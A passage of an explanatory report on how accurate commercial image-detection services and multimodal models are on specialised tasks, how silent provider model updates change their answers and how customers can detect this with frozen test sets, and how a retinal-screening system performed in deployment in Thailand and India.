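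The paper reports two overall scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with class names alone, 13.3 in the main results and 5.6 in a comparison with other benchmarks. The choice of prompt does not explain the difference, because in a separate test Gemini scored 13.3 when finding all the classes at once and 8.6 when finding them one at a time. The 5.6 also cannot be the average of the domain scores unless most of the datasets were medical, because Gemini scored at least 8.4 in every other domain. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier round of testing. That would also explain why Robicheaux and colleagues write that specialised detectors consistently beat multimodal models, even though three of the four detectors they tested scored below 13.3.

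The abstract has a smaller discrepancy. It reports that GroundingDINO and Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba, score below 2% on "challenging medical imaging datasets", but GroundingDINO's medical average is 2.1. The claim would hold for the 20-dataset subset that Robicheaux and colleagues used for a competition, where GroundingDINO's medical score was 0.4. A customer with medical images would make the same decision with any of these numbers.

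### Whether the benchmark is too hard

Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that a model could not solve from class names alone, so poor scores with class names alone partly reflect that choice. GroundingDINO's 15.7 is therefore not an estimate of how it would do on a typical specialised task. It scored 49.2 on ODinW-13, an earlier benchmark with datasets from the same website. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.7 on ODinW-13, and 41.9 when the prompt named only the classes in the image, which leaves far less room for false alarms. The power company would similarly underestimate false alarms if it tested a prompt about cracks only on photographs that contained them.

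The selection cannot explain everything, because the smallest YOLOv8 reached 54.9 on the same test images. The images must therefore contain enough information for a model to find the objects, and the labels must be fairly consistent. Consistent labels can still be wrong, and Robicheaux and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully verify the medical ones. A detector trained on these labels also learns the annotators' habits, such as how tightly they draw boxes, while a zero-shot model has no examples to learn them from.

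Obscure class names do not seem to be the whole problem either, since written definitions of the classes did not consistently improve results. Robicheaux and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft the definitions, then corrected them by hand. With the definitions, the largest Qwen2.5-VL model rose only from 5.4 to 7.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 13.3 to 6.1. Real instructions, which engineers refine as they discuss difficult cases with annotators, might have worked better.

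Roboflow also has a commercial interest in concluding that customers need to train their own models. This is a good reason to scrutinise the choice of datasets, where the authors had the most freedom, but less reason to doubt the measurements, because the data and code are public and three of the authors are at Carnegie Mellon University. The gap between zero-shot and trained models is also about ten times as large as the difference between the two evaluation programs.

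### What a few training examples add

Fine-tuning on ten examples per class raised GroundingDINO's score from 15.7 to 33.3. The gain was largest on industrial images, at 27 points, and smallest on aerial ones, at 10. Each example is one labelled object. At 200 cracked insulators a month, the power company could collect ten from a day or two of flights. Its results might be a little worse than the benchmark's, because Robicheaux and colleagues chose sets of examples with large objects, and cracks are small.

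Broad pretraining still helped. YOLOv8 models, which had much narrower pretraining, reached only 20 to 23 with the same ten examples per class. How the examples were used also mattered. When Robicheaux and colleagues put them in Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt instead of using them for further training, the score fell from 13.3 to 9.2.

In the competition on 20 of the datasets, 25 teams entered and the winner scored 50.1 with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO. On medical images the winner scored 42.8. The winning team had first pretrained its detector on five million selected web images, so its method needed many images from outside the new domain as well as the few from within it.

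With the full training data, the YOLO detectors scored between 54.9 and 56.5, and model size made little difference. The medium YOLOv8 beat the smallest by 13 points on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, but by only 1.5 points on Roboflow100-VL. A customer who compared the two on COCO would greatly overestimate the benefit of the larger model.

A difference that small can be due to chance. Robicheaux and colleagues trained YOLOv8 ten times on ten examples per class, changing only the random seed, and the scores on a single dataset had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The power company has only one dataset, so if one fine-tuned detector beat another by two points after a single training run each, retraining both could easily reverse the result.

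These gains come from models that customers can download and train. Robicheaux and colleagues did not test the custom-label products that cloud providers sell, which may do better or worse than GroundingDINO with the same ten examples.

### Satellite, drone and eye images

Studies by other groups also find that relevant training data matter a great deal, although none of them tested a commercial service. In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) trained detectors to find rooftop solar panels in Madagascar on satellite and drone images. They compared five sizes of YOLO11, a newer version of YOLO, in 180 training runs that varied the amount of training data and the image resolution. The smallest model, with 2.6 million parameters, ranked second, and the gap between it and the best was within the variation between runs. The largest model, with 57 million parameters, did no better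 than the smallest.

Resolution mattered more. With 897 training images, raising the image size from 416 to 1,280 pixels helped about as much as collecting ten times as many images at 416 pixels. This is useful for the power company because a hairline crack could disappear when software shrinks a photograph. But even the smallest model's best mAP was only 45.9, with a lenient overlap requirement of 0.5, so thousands of local training images do not guarantee a good detector.

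In *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models*, Hallitschke, Eickhoff and Berens (2026) isolated the effect of the training source by fine-tuning identical copies of CLIP on different collections of retinal images and text. They then trained a simple output layer for each of 110 diagnostic tasks and measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. The copy trained on figures and captions from ophthalmology articles averaged 88.6%, compared with 85.7% for the copy trained on medical reports.

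The collection from articles was larger, but its size does not seem to explain its advantage. When Hallitschke and colleagues cut it to the same number of images as the collection of reports, performance did not fall. They think the articles helped because they are so rich in specialist content. As with the power company's cracks, a model with an AUROC of 88.6% can still produce many false alarms when a disease is rare.

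Specialised training can also be too narrow. In *ChangeT³*, Niranjan, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare satellite images from two dates and mark new or altered buildings. On test images from the same collection, the best model they trained from scratch had an average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, of 80.6 out of 100. That score is somewhat optimistic because they also used the test images to choose which saved version of each model to keep. Every model they trained only on that collection failed on three other collections of satellite images. This may be partly because what counts as a change differs between collections. Even so, a model that a supplier describes as trained on satellite images, or on power lines, may not work on a customer's own images of the same subject.

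### Newer models and better prompts

The best evidence on whether newer general models need less training comes from Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, on the same 20 competition datasets. With class names alone it scored 21.9, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 15.5 in the earlier tests. Some of that gain may reflect differences between the tests, since the same version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 5.0 in the earlier ones and 7.1 in the new ones. Three of the researchers also worked on Roboflow100-VL, so this is not an independent replication. The datasets are also public, and Google may have included some of them in Gemini 3 Pro's training data.

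Gemini 3 Pro made better use of extra information than its predecessor. Written definitions raised its score to 23.0, and adding example images raised it to 23.9. Smaller models still did poorly with example images. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's newer model, scored 11.4 with definitions but only 7.0 with both definitions and example images.

Gare and colleagues therefore developed DetPO, which uses the example images to produce better text. The model first describes each class from ten labelled examples and contrasts it with the other classes. DetPO then runs the model on the example images and collects the worst false alarms and the worst misses. The model compares these with a correct example and rewrites the description, narrowing it to exclude a false alarm or widening it to include a miss. The process repeats until the score on the examples stops improving. DetPO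 doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a customer could use it with a commercial service. For the results below, a second model also estimated how likely each of Gemini's boxes was to be correct.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro, definitions and examples | Gemini 3 Pro with DetPO | GroundingDINO, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 27.0 | 26.2 | 39.9 |
| Documents | 26.7 | 35.7 | 34.5 |
| Plants and animals | 31.3 | 35.4 | 45.7 |
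| Industrial | 26.2 | 23.3 | 37.8 |
| Medical | 2.6 | 3.9 | 23.3 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 28.2 | 26.3 |
| Other | 13.3 | 20.4 | 24.7 |
| All 20 datasets | 23.8 | 26.3 | 33.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro has become quite good at documents and sports, where it beats the fine-tuned detector when used with DetPO. It is still nearly useless on medical images, and Gare and colleagues suggest that better prompts cannot help much when the model starts out so weak. On industrial images, DetPO lowered the score, while a different automatic prompt-writing method raised it to 32.7. Each domain has only about three datasets, so a single dataset could account for such differences.

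DetPO helped a weaker model much more. It raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 21.6, almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro's score without DetPO. Some of what looks like a lack of visual ability in a zero-shot test may therefore come from the prompt.

Gare and colleagues expect that the next generation of multimodal models, with DetPO, will overtake fine-tuned models such as GroundingDINO. That may well happen, but GroundingDINO's score of 33.4 is low for a fine-tuned model, since the competition winner had already reached 50.1 on these datasets in 2025.

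In one of the 20 datasets, which closely resembles the power company's problem, the model has to tell defective fishplates (the metal bars that join two lengths of rail) from sound ones. With the ordinary prompt, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL labelled 98% of the sound fishplates as defective. The improved prompt and scoring raised the share of sound ones it labelled correctly to at most 12%. If the power company's model did as badly with the ordinary prompt, it would flag about 9,600 of the 9,800 intact insulators for inspectors each month. Qwen3-VL can evidently find a fishplate but has much more trouble judging its condition, which is what an insulator inspection requires.

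### Familiar objects in bad conditions

Multimodal models do far better when the objects are familiar and only the conditions are unusual. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection*. They used 1,126 road images with problems such as rain, snow, fog and glare, along with some odd objects such as overturned trucks. The models had to find 11 everyday classes, including cars, people and traffic lights. Zhou and colleagues drew rulers along the top and left edges of each image to help the models give accurate coordinates. They compared the results with those of two specialised detectors, the older YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4.

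Gemini 3 had the highest sensitivity of all twelve systems, and the highest mAP when a box counted as correct at an overlap of 0.5. On the stricter measure that Roboflow100-VL also uses, it scored 40.7 and RT-DETRv4 scored 42.0. So Gemini 3 found the objects at least as well as the specialised detectors but placed the boxes slightly less precisely. The other multimodal models' results varied widely, and larger models did not reliably rank higher.

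The result was different for artificially degraded images, such as those with added glare. YOLOv5 had the highest mAP on these at an overlap threshold of 0.5, while RT-DETRv4 led on sensitivity and on the stricter measure. Models can therefore rank differently on artificially degraded images than on images taken in real bad weather. To find out which service works best in fog, the power company would learn more from a few hundred foggy photographs than from clear ones blurred on a computer.

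Gemini 3 scored 40.7 on cars and people in terrible weather, while Gemini 3 Pro scored only 23.8 across the 20 specialised datasets. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Bad weather may be less of a problem for such a model than a specialised task like identifying cracked insulators.

### Visual puzzles and the meaning of "out of distribution"

The newest models also do well on some tasks that require close inspection of an image. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate six kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting objects, solving mazes and tracing paths, and trained small multimodal models on 600,000 of these puzzles. Some of the models used the AdaLoop modification, which passes an image through part of the network several times and uses the question to guide each pass. The team also tested leading commercial models on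 puzzles without training them first, using their highest reasoning settings and no tools.

Han and colleagues' "in-distribution" test set has puzzles with the same rules and difficulty levels as the training puzzles. Their "out-of-distribution" set has harder puzzles, such as ones with larger grids, and puzzles with new rules or a new appearance.

| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
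|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, zero-shot | 86.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, zero-shot | 82.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, zero-shot | 62.8% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6, zero-shot | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters), zero-shot | 12.0% | 9.1% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 49.9% | 23.9% |
| The same model, trained with AdaLoop | 64.6% | 32.4% |

Argon, Google's newest model, counted objects correctly in 98% of the puzzles of that kind, and both Argon and OpenAI's Astra scored far higher than the small models trained on 600,000 examples. Small models with specialised training still outperformed some commercial models. PaliGemma 2, another small model, scored 75.2% and 43.9% on the two sets with AdaLoop, beating Claude Opus 5.5 on both.

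The commercial models attempted only a tenth of the test puzzles, 360 from each set. With so few puzzles, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the ranking of Argon and Astra is uncertain. For a single kind of puzzle, with 60 examples, the margin can reach 13 points.

The column headings mean something different for the commercial models, because Han and colleagues define the two sets by their own training puzzles, which Argon and Astra never received. Neither set is in-distribution for those models in that sense. Google and OpenAI may have trained on mazes and metro maps from other sources, but outsiders cannot tell whether those were more like the first set or the second. Argon's 11-point fall may simply be because larger grids are harder.

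For the fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL, the headings are accurate, but its fall from 49.9% to 23.9% combines the effects of unfamiliar puzzles and harder ones. The size of the fall is not a reliable sign of how much the model depends on its training puzzles. It lost half its score while Argon lost only an eighth, but Grok 4.6 also lost nearly half without having trained on any of those puzzles. To measure the shift alone, Han and colleagues would need to test puzzles that look different from the training ones but are no harder, and report those scores separately.

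## When the provider changes the model

A photograph that the power company sends to a service in March and again in September can get two different answers. Nothing about the photograph or its correct label has changed, but the provider has replaced the model that answers at the same web address. This is API shift, named after the application programming interface (API) through which the company's software calls the service. If f_old and f_new are the models before and after the update, then for some images

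f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)

even though P(x, y) is the same as before. The software keeps running and may receive no warning.

### Four kinds of update

Providers retrain their models on new data or move to a new design. This may raise average accuracy, but the new model can still fail on images that the old one got right. Suppose the service finds 180 of 200 cracked insulators both before and after an update. If the new model finds 15 that the old one missed, it must also miss 15 that the old one found. Sensitivity stays at 90%, but inspectors who had learned which cracks the system tends to miss will now look in the wrong places.

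Providers also add labels, and AWS says it does so frequently for Rekognition. Even correct new labels can displace one that the company needs. If its software requests only the ten highest-scoring labels, and an update adds "ceramic" and "overhead line" near the top, "insulator" may drop off the list.

An update can also shift the scores without changing how the model ranks photographs. Suppose the new model scores every photograph five points lower than the old one did. If 40 of the 180 cracked insulators that the company used to flag had scores between 80 and 85, they now fall below its threshold of 80, and sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. The company could restore the original sensitivity by lowering the threshold to 75, provided it knew about the change.

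Providers also retire old versions. If calls to a retired version fail, as they will with Microsoft's Image Analysis, the customer notices. If the provider redirects those calls to a successor instead, the customer may end up using a model it has not tested.

### Three services over eleven months

In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same photographs to the labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft during two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. They used three sets: 30 photographs that one of them took, 1,650 from the research group's personal collections, and 5,000 from COCO. They sent the smallest set nine times and each of the larger ones 22 times, about eight days apart. In the results they call the services A, B and C without saying which is which.

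All three services gave the same top label to only 3.3% of the photographs in the small set, 2.7% of those in the personal collections and 4.7% of those from COCO. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy, because Cummaudo and colleagues compared the words exactly, so "car" and "automobile" counted as a disagreement. Service A labelled one photograph "carrot", service B labelled it "indoor" and service C labelled it "spoon", and all three could be correct. Because the labels differ, a customer who switches providers will probably have to rewrite the software that reads them.

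Most answers were stable over time, except those from service A, which changed its top label for 16.19% of the personal photographs and 5.85% of the COCO images. The researchers did not check whether the new labels were better. A customer who used COCO to watch for updates would have seen about a third as much change as on the personal photographs, so tests on a public collection may understate how much an update affects a customer's own images.

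Where the top label stayed the same, its score changed by at most about 0.00001, which Cummaudo and colleagues attributed to statistical noise. Two services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study. A program that looks for "insulator" may not recognise "Insulator".

### Image results from 2020 to 2022

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is the largest record of such changes. It contains 1,761,417 predictions collected from commercial services between 2020 and 2022, across six tasks in images, speech and text. It tested three services on each of 21 datasets, and performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 service-dataset pairs.

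They used two measures to describe changes that accuracy can hide. Write f(x, t) for the service's answer to input x at time t, and q(x, t) for its confidence score. Prediction overlap is the share of the n inputs that get the same answer both times:

prediction overlap = (1/n) × Σ 1{f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)}

The term 1{…} is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Confidence movement is the average change in score among the inputs whose answer stayed the same:

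confidence movement = Σ 1{f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)} × [q(x, t₁) − q(x, t₂)] / Σ 1{f(x, t₁) = f(x, t₂)}

A rise in confidence is positive in the reported results, so t₁ must be the later date, although the paper's wording leaves this unclear.

The 60% figure combines speech, text and image tasks, which are very different. Every speech service changed many of its answers, and Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits rose from 30.1% to 54.3% in a year. Among the text services, Baidu's tool for judging whether a review was positive gave identical answers throughout. A customer who works with photographs therefore needs to see the image results separately.

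Accuracy barely changed for three services that identify the emotion on a face. Only two of the 12 combinations of service and dataset moved by more than a percentage point. Microsoft's accuracy rose by 3 points on one dataset, and Google's fell by 1.1 on another. Even though Microsoft's service scored 71.7% on a third dataset every year, on average about 3% of its answers differed between any two years.

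Services that tag the objects in a photograph changed much more. An image can have several correct tags, so Chen and colleagues scored each image by the number of tags that the service and the reference labels share, divided by the number that appear in either:

accuracy for one image = |returned ∩ correct| / |returned ∪ correct|

They sent the images to the services in October 2020 and again in February 2022. On COCO, Microsoft's average accuracy rose by about 10 points and Google's by about one, while that of Everypixel, a smaller provider, fell from 47% to 27%. A customer who chose Everypixel over Google in 2020 for its higher accuracy would have had the less accurate service by 2022. On the other two photo collections, Google gained 3.7 points on one and lost one point on the other. As Microsoft's accuracy improved, the gap between its accuracy on images of men and on images of women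 widened.

Everypixel returned the same answer as before for fewer than 30% of the COCO images. This figure probably overstates the change. If the overlap formula requires the whole set of tags to match, an image with six tags counts as changed when one of them disappears.

After the update, the service's confidence scores rose slightly on all three photo collections while its accuracy fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the update removed correct tags that had low scores. In their appendix, one photograph is tagged "person" (0.90), "sports ball" (0.78) and "tennis racket" (0.45). Removing the "tennis racket" tag would raise the average score from 0.71 to 0.84 and, if all three tags were correct, lower accuracy from 100% to 67%. But their definition of confidence movement excludes any image whose tags have changed, so either they calculated it over all the images or the scores rose for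 some other reason. In both cases, a customer who took rising scores as a sign of better performance would have been wrong.

Updates also come at irregular intervals. When the team repeated the tests in August 2022, the tagging services had hardly changed in six months. But Google's text-recognition service gave different answers on more than 80% of the images in a set of shop-sign photographs, and its accuracy on that set rose four percentage points to 60%.

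### Estimating the change with fewer queries

An update can improve overall accuracy and still be bad news for the power company. Suppose these are the shares of all photographs before and after one:

| | Flagged before | Not flagged before | Flagged after | Not flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Intact | 4.9% | 93.1% | 3.9% | 94.1% |

Accuracy goes up from 94.9% to 95.7% because there are fewer false alarms, but the number of missed cracks doubles. A table of this kind, with a row for each correct label and a column for each answer, is a confusion matrix. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, proposed measuring API shift as the difference between the new matrix and the old one:

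ΔC(i, j) = C_new(i, j) − C_old(i, j)

C(i, j) is the share of inputs that have the correct label i and get the answer j. C_new can be estimated by sending the service a random sample of labelled inputs, but most of the power company's sample would be easy photographs of intact insulators, from which it would learn very little. The team's method, MASA, sends more of the inputs whose answers are hard to predict.

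1. The customer starts with a large labelled collection and the old confusion matrix, and decides how many queries to pay for.
2. The customer divides the collection into groups by correct label and difficulty. A cheap public model can supply the difficulty, for example through its confidence scores.
3. MASA sends two random inputs from each group to the service.
4. It calculates an uncertainty score σ for each group, where σ² = 1 − Σ_j (share of answers that are label j)². If every answer in the group is the same, σ is 0. If half the answers are "cracked" and half "intact", σ² is 0.5.
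5. It sends the next input from the group with the highest value of (p/N) × (σ + ⁴√(a/N)), where p is the group's share of the collection, N is the number of its inputs sent so far and a is a constant, which the researchers set to 1. The second term keeps MASA from neglecting a group just because its first few answers happened to agree.
6. It updates N and σ for that group and repeats step 5 until the queries run out.
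7. It multiplies the share of each answer within each group by p, adds up the groups with the same correct label, and subtracts the old matrix.

The rule in step 5 approximates the best possible allocation. With N queries to a group, the expected squared error from that group is p²σ²/N. For a fixed total, the sum of these errors is smallest when N is proportional to p × σ. For a collection of 1,000 photographs, the power company might have these groups:

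| Group | Photographs | Chance that the service flags one | Random sample of 200 | Best allocation of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, easy | 800 | 1% | 160 | 100 |
| Intact, hard | 100 | 30% | 20 | 58 |
| Cracked, easy | 60 | 95% | 12 | 17 |
| Cracked, hard | 40 | 50% | 8 | 25 |

The hard cracks get three times as many queries as in a random sample. By default, the method treats errors in all cells of the matrix as equally important. A customer can weight the cells differently. If the company cared only about missed cracks, it would spend all its queries on cracked insulators.

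Chen and colleagues tested MASA on the 12 of 36 cases in which a service's accuracy had changed by more than one point between spring 2020 and spring 2021. Ten of the 12 involved speech or text. To guarantee, with 95% probability, an error of at most 1% over the whole matrix (the square root of the summed squared errors), MASA needed between 51% and 94% fewer queries than random sampling. In the two image cases, both about facial emotions, it needed 2,600 queries instead of 19,900 for Microsoft's service (87% fewer) and 4,200 instead of 17,900 for Google's (77% fewer).

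These savings have limited practical value. FER+, the collection used for the Microsoft case, has only 6,358 images in *HAPI*. If the 2021 study used the same set, sending every image once would have taken about a third as many queries as random sampling and given the exact change on that set. At the price listed in *HAPI*, $10 for 10,000 calls, the 17,300 queries MASA saved would have cost about $17. The customer still has to label the whole collection beforehand, and an engineer's time is likely to cost far more than the calls.

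MASA is more useful when each query is expensive and the labelled collection is very large. It also works best with few distinct labels, because it has to sample every combination of label and difficulty. With COCO's 80 classes and three difficulty levels, just the first two inputs per combination would take 480 queries.

### What customers can find out in 2026

Services have continued to change since those studies. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) measured how well Rekognition and other services could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. The researchers gathered recent pictures of 80 celebrities in 2022 and new pictures of the same people in 2024. Rekognition did better in 2024. To check whether the new pictures were just easier, the researchers sent the 2022 pictures to the 2024 service. The improvement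 remained, so they concluded that Amazon had probably updated the model in between. This result covers only face matching, so it is not evidence that Rekognition's label detection changed at the same time.

Some providers of multimodal models offer dated snapshots, which let a customer keep requesting the version it tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records on generative models and found that only seven identified the version used with a dated snapshot or something equally precise. The rest used names such as a model family or a consumer product, which can refer to different systems at different times. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the model families tested already had a public successor by the time the research appeared. The provider will eventually retire even a dated snapshot, so the power company should plan to test the successor while both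 are available.

Customers also have to trust the provider that a version name still refers to the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 language-model addresses at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded its log probability, which is cheap to obtain and sensitive to small changes in the model. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay fixed because anyone can download them. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some may be false alarms or harmless adjustments to the providers' software.

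Other tests ask whether an interface serves the model it claims to serve. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a sample from the interface. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, it does this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are answers from the interface, and k measures how similar two answers are, character by character or token by token. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. The test requires only answers from the provider.

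*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the interface for each prompt and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then ranks the interface's answer among them using the local copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. The test was good at detecting a completely different model, but neither it nor the rival methods could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, in which the model's numbers are rounded to save memory.

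A provider that sends only some requests to another model is even harder to detect. In the four main tests in *API-TAIL* (2026), the detection rate with 200 queries and a substitute answering 10% of them ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that a close enough imitation of the right model could in principle pass both of the identity tests it used.

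These tests were developed for language models, and most need a trusted copy to compare with. The power company has no such copy of Rekognition or Gemini, but it can save the answers it receives on the day it validates the service and compare later answers with those. This can show that the answers have changed, which matters more to the company than which model the provider runs, though it cannot prove which model that is.

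### Building a frozen test set

To do this, the company needs a frozen test set, a collection of labelled photographs that it keeps unchanged and sends to the service repeatedly. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended something similar in 2019. The company might take 200 cracked and 400 intact insulators from its routine flights, covering as many seasons, drones and insulator types as it can. It should include many photographs with scores near its threshold, since a small change in the model will affect those first. Engineers label all the photographs by a written rule and record any disagreements.

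The company then stores the exact files, because compressing them again would change the input. It also keeps the settings the same, including the minimum score or the wording of the prompt. Each time, it saves the complete response with the date and any version number the service returns. If it saved only the label, "cracked" or "intact", it would miss a drop in scores that had not yet fallen below the minimum.

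On the first day, the company should send the whole set at least twice. If a fixed-label service behaves like the ones in the 2019 study, the two runs will be almost identical, and any later difference larger than rounding means something has changed. A multimodal model may answer differently each time. If 4% of its answers differ between two runs on the same day, a 5% difference a month later is weak evidence of an update, and the company would need several runs from each date to tell whether the model had changed.

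Each weekly run of 600 photographs would cost 90 cents at Google's 2022 image-tagging price of $15 per 10,000. The company could also run the set whenever the provider announces a new version or the version number in the response changes.

Once the answers have changed, the company has to decide whether they have become worse. Suppose the service now finds 170 of the 200 cracks instead of 180. If it lost 20 cracks and gained 10, the result could easily be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Losing 15 and gaining 5 gives the same net loss, but a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The company should therefore compare the answers photograph by photograph as well as the totals.

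A frozen set can miss an update that affects few photographs. If an update changes the answers for a share r of the photographs like those in the set, the chance that n of them reveal it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a set of 300 photographs, the company has a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of photographs, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. If the set contains no snow, the company can't use it to detect an update that makes the service worse on snowy photographs. The company could also process more than 2,000 live photographs with a new model between weekly runs before anyone noticed.

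The set cannot detect distribution shift, because its images never change. If the company buys new drones and the service does badly on their photographs, results on the frozen set will stay the same, so the company has to monitor its live images separately. The labels are frozen too, so when engineers change the labelling rule, they have to relabel the set and recalculate the old results. If they adjust the prompt after every run to do better on the same 600 photographs, the score will rise whether or not the service finds more cracks on the next flight.

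## What happened to accuracy in deployed systems

The best-measured deployments are specialised products, such as eye-disease detectors, mammogram readers and police face recognition. Error rates for general services like Rekognition and Gemini come mostly from researchers' test images rather than customers' daily work. Hospitals already employ people who can check a sample of diagnoses, but a company sorting a photo library rarely has a reason to count mistakes.

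Unlike a general service, a specialised product is trained on the right kind of image and has its threshold set for one task. If its results still change when the clinic or the camera changes, customers of a general service should expect similar problems. Good results are less transferable. For example, an eye-disease detector's success in new clinics is almost no evidence that Gemini can detect a cracked insulator for the power company.

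Distribution shift is also only one of several reasons a deployed system makes mistakes. Suppose the power company buys new drones, and the number of cracked insulators that never reach a repair crew rises from 20 a month to 60. The new camera may have made cracks harder for the service to recognise, which would be a distribution shift. But a manager may have raised the threshold in the same month to reduce false alarms, or inspectors may have dismissed 40 photographs that the service had correctly flagged. If the service also misses 60 cracks on the old drones' photographs, the company had overestimated its accuracy from the start.

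### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA) screens photographs of the back of the eye for it. The system's first test in Thailand, reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 stored images from the national screening programme. A panel of retinal specialists determined the correct labels. For moderate or worse disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders.

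All those images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, but working clinics also produce unclear ones. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that conditions in and around the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Interviews and observation are a good way to find out why a system struggles in a clinic, but they cannot measure how much accuracy it loses.

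*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) measured accuracy in use. The system graded photographs of 7,651 patients during screening between December 2018 and March 2020, and a specialist checked every image as a safeguard. The system was right about the presence or absence of sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists its sensitivity in that study as 91.4% and its specificity as 95.4%.

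The difference between 97% and 91.4% does not measure the effect of moving from stored photographs to live patients, because the first figure includes moderate disease and the second covers only disease that threatens sight. Brant and colleagues also list a Thai study that used the same system on stored photographs from two successive screenings within two years. Its sensitivity to sight-threatening disease was 95.0% at the first screening and 90.1% at the second. Chance may explain some of that fall. The first screening may also have sent the most obvious cases for treatment, leaving fainter ones for the second.

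### The audit in India

Aravind, a chain of Indian eye hospitals, has used ARDA to screen more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537 patients, with one photograph each, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. On the photographs clear enough to grade, the results were:

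| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs with the disease | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients with the disease whom the system did not refer | 0% | 3.7% |

The second column also includes diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Brant and colleagues concluded that the system performed about as well as it had in earlier studies. They believe theirs was the first large check of any approved eye-disease AI after its release.

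The zero in the last row depends on the clinics' referral threshold. ARDA graded four patients with severe disease as moderate, but the clinics refer everyone with moderate disease or worse, so all four still qualified for referral. The audit included only 146 severe cases, so a true miss rate of about 2% could still have produced no misses.

This safety came with extra referrals. ARDA rejected 947 of the 4,537 photographs as too poor to grade for retinopathy, and the clinics refer those patients too. The specialists rejected only 596, so ARDA must have rejected at least 351 photographs that the specialists could read. It rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of photographs of younger people, possibly because cataracts are more common with age. ARDA graded another 674 photographs as moderate or worse, which brings the total to at least 1,621 referrals, or 36% of the sample.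 In the live Thai study, 31.5% of patients were referred, although some were referred for poor eyesight rather than for a suspicious photograph. If the power company worked the same way, it would send about 3,600 photographs a month to its inspectors.

The good result warrants caution for three reasons. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which the three graders reached a consensus, and the excluded ones were probably harder for ARDA as well. Some authors came from Google, Aravind and Verily, a sister company of Google that brought the system to market. The headline figures pool four and a half years of images, with about eight severe cases per quarter, too few to reveal a temporary fall in sensitivity.

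The deployment conditions were also favourable. ARDA's developers had trained it on more than 130,000 images, including three collections from Indian hospitals, and had tested it on Indian patients before the audit. The clinics used three models of camera. The audit is good evidence that accuracy can last for years when the training images resemble the ones in use, but a hospital with different patients and cameras cannot use it to predict how accurate the system will be there.

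### Mammograms and chest X-rays

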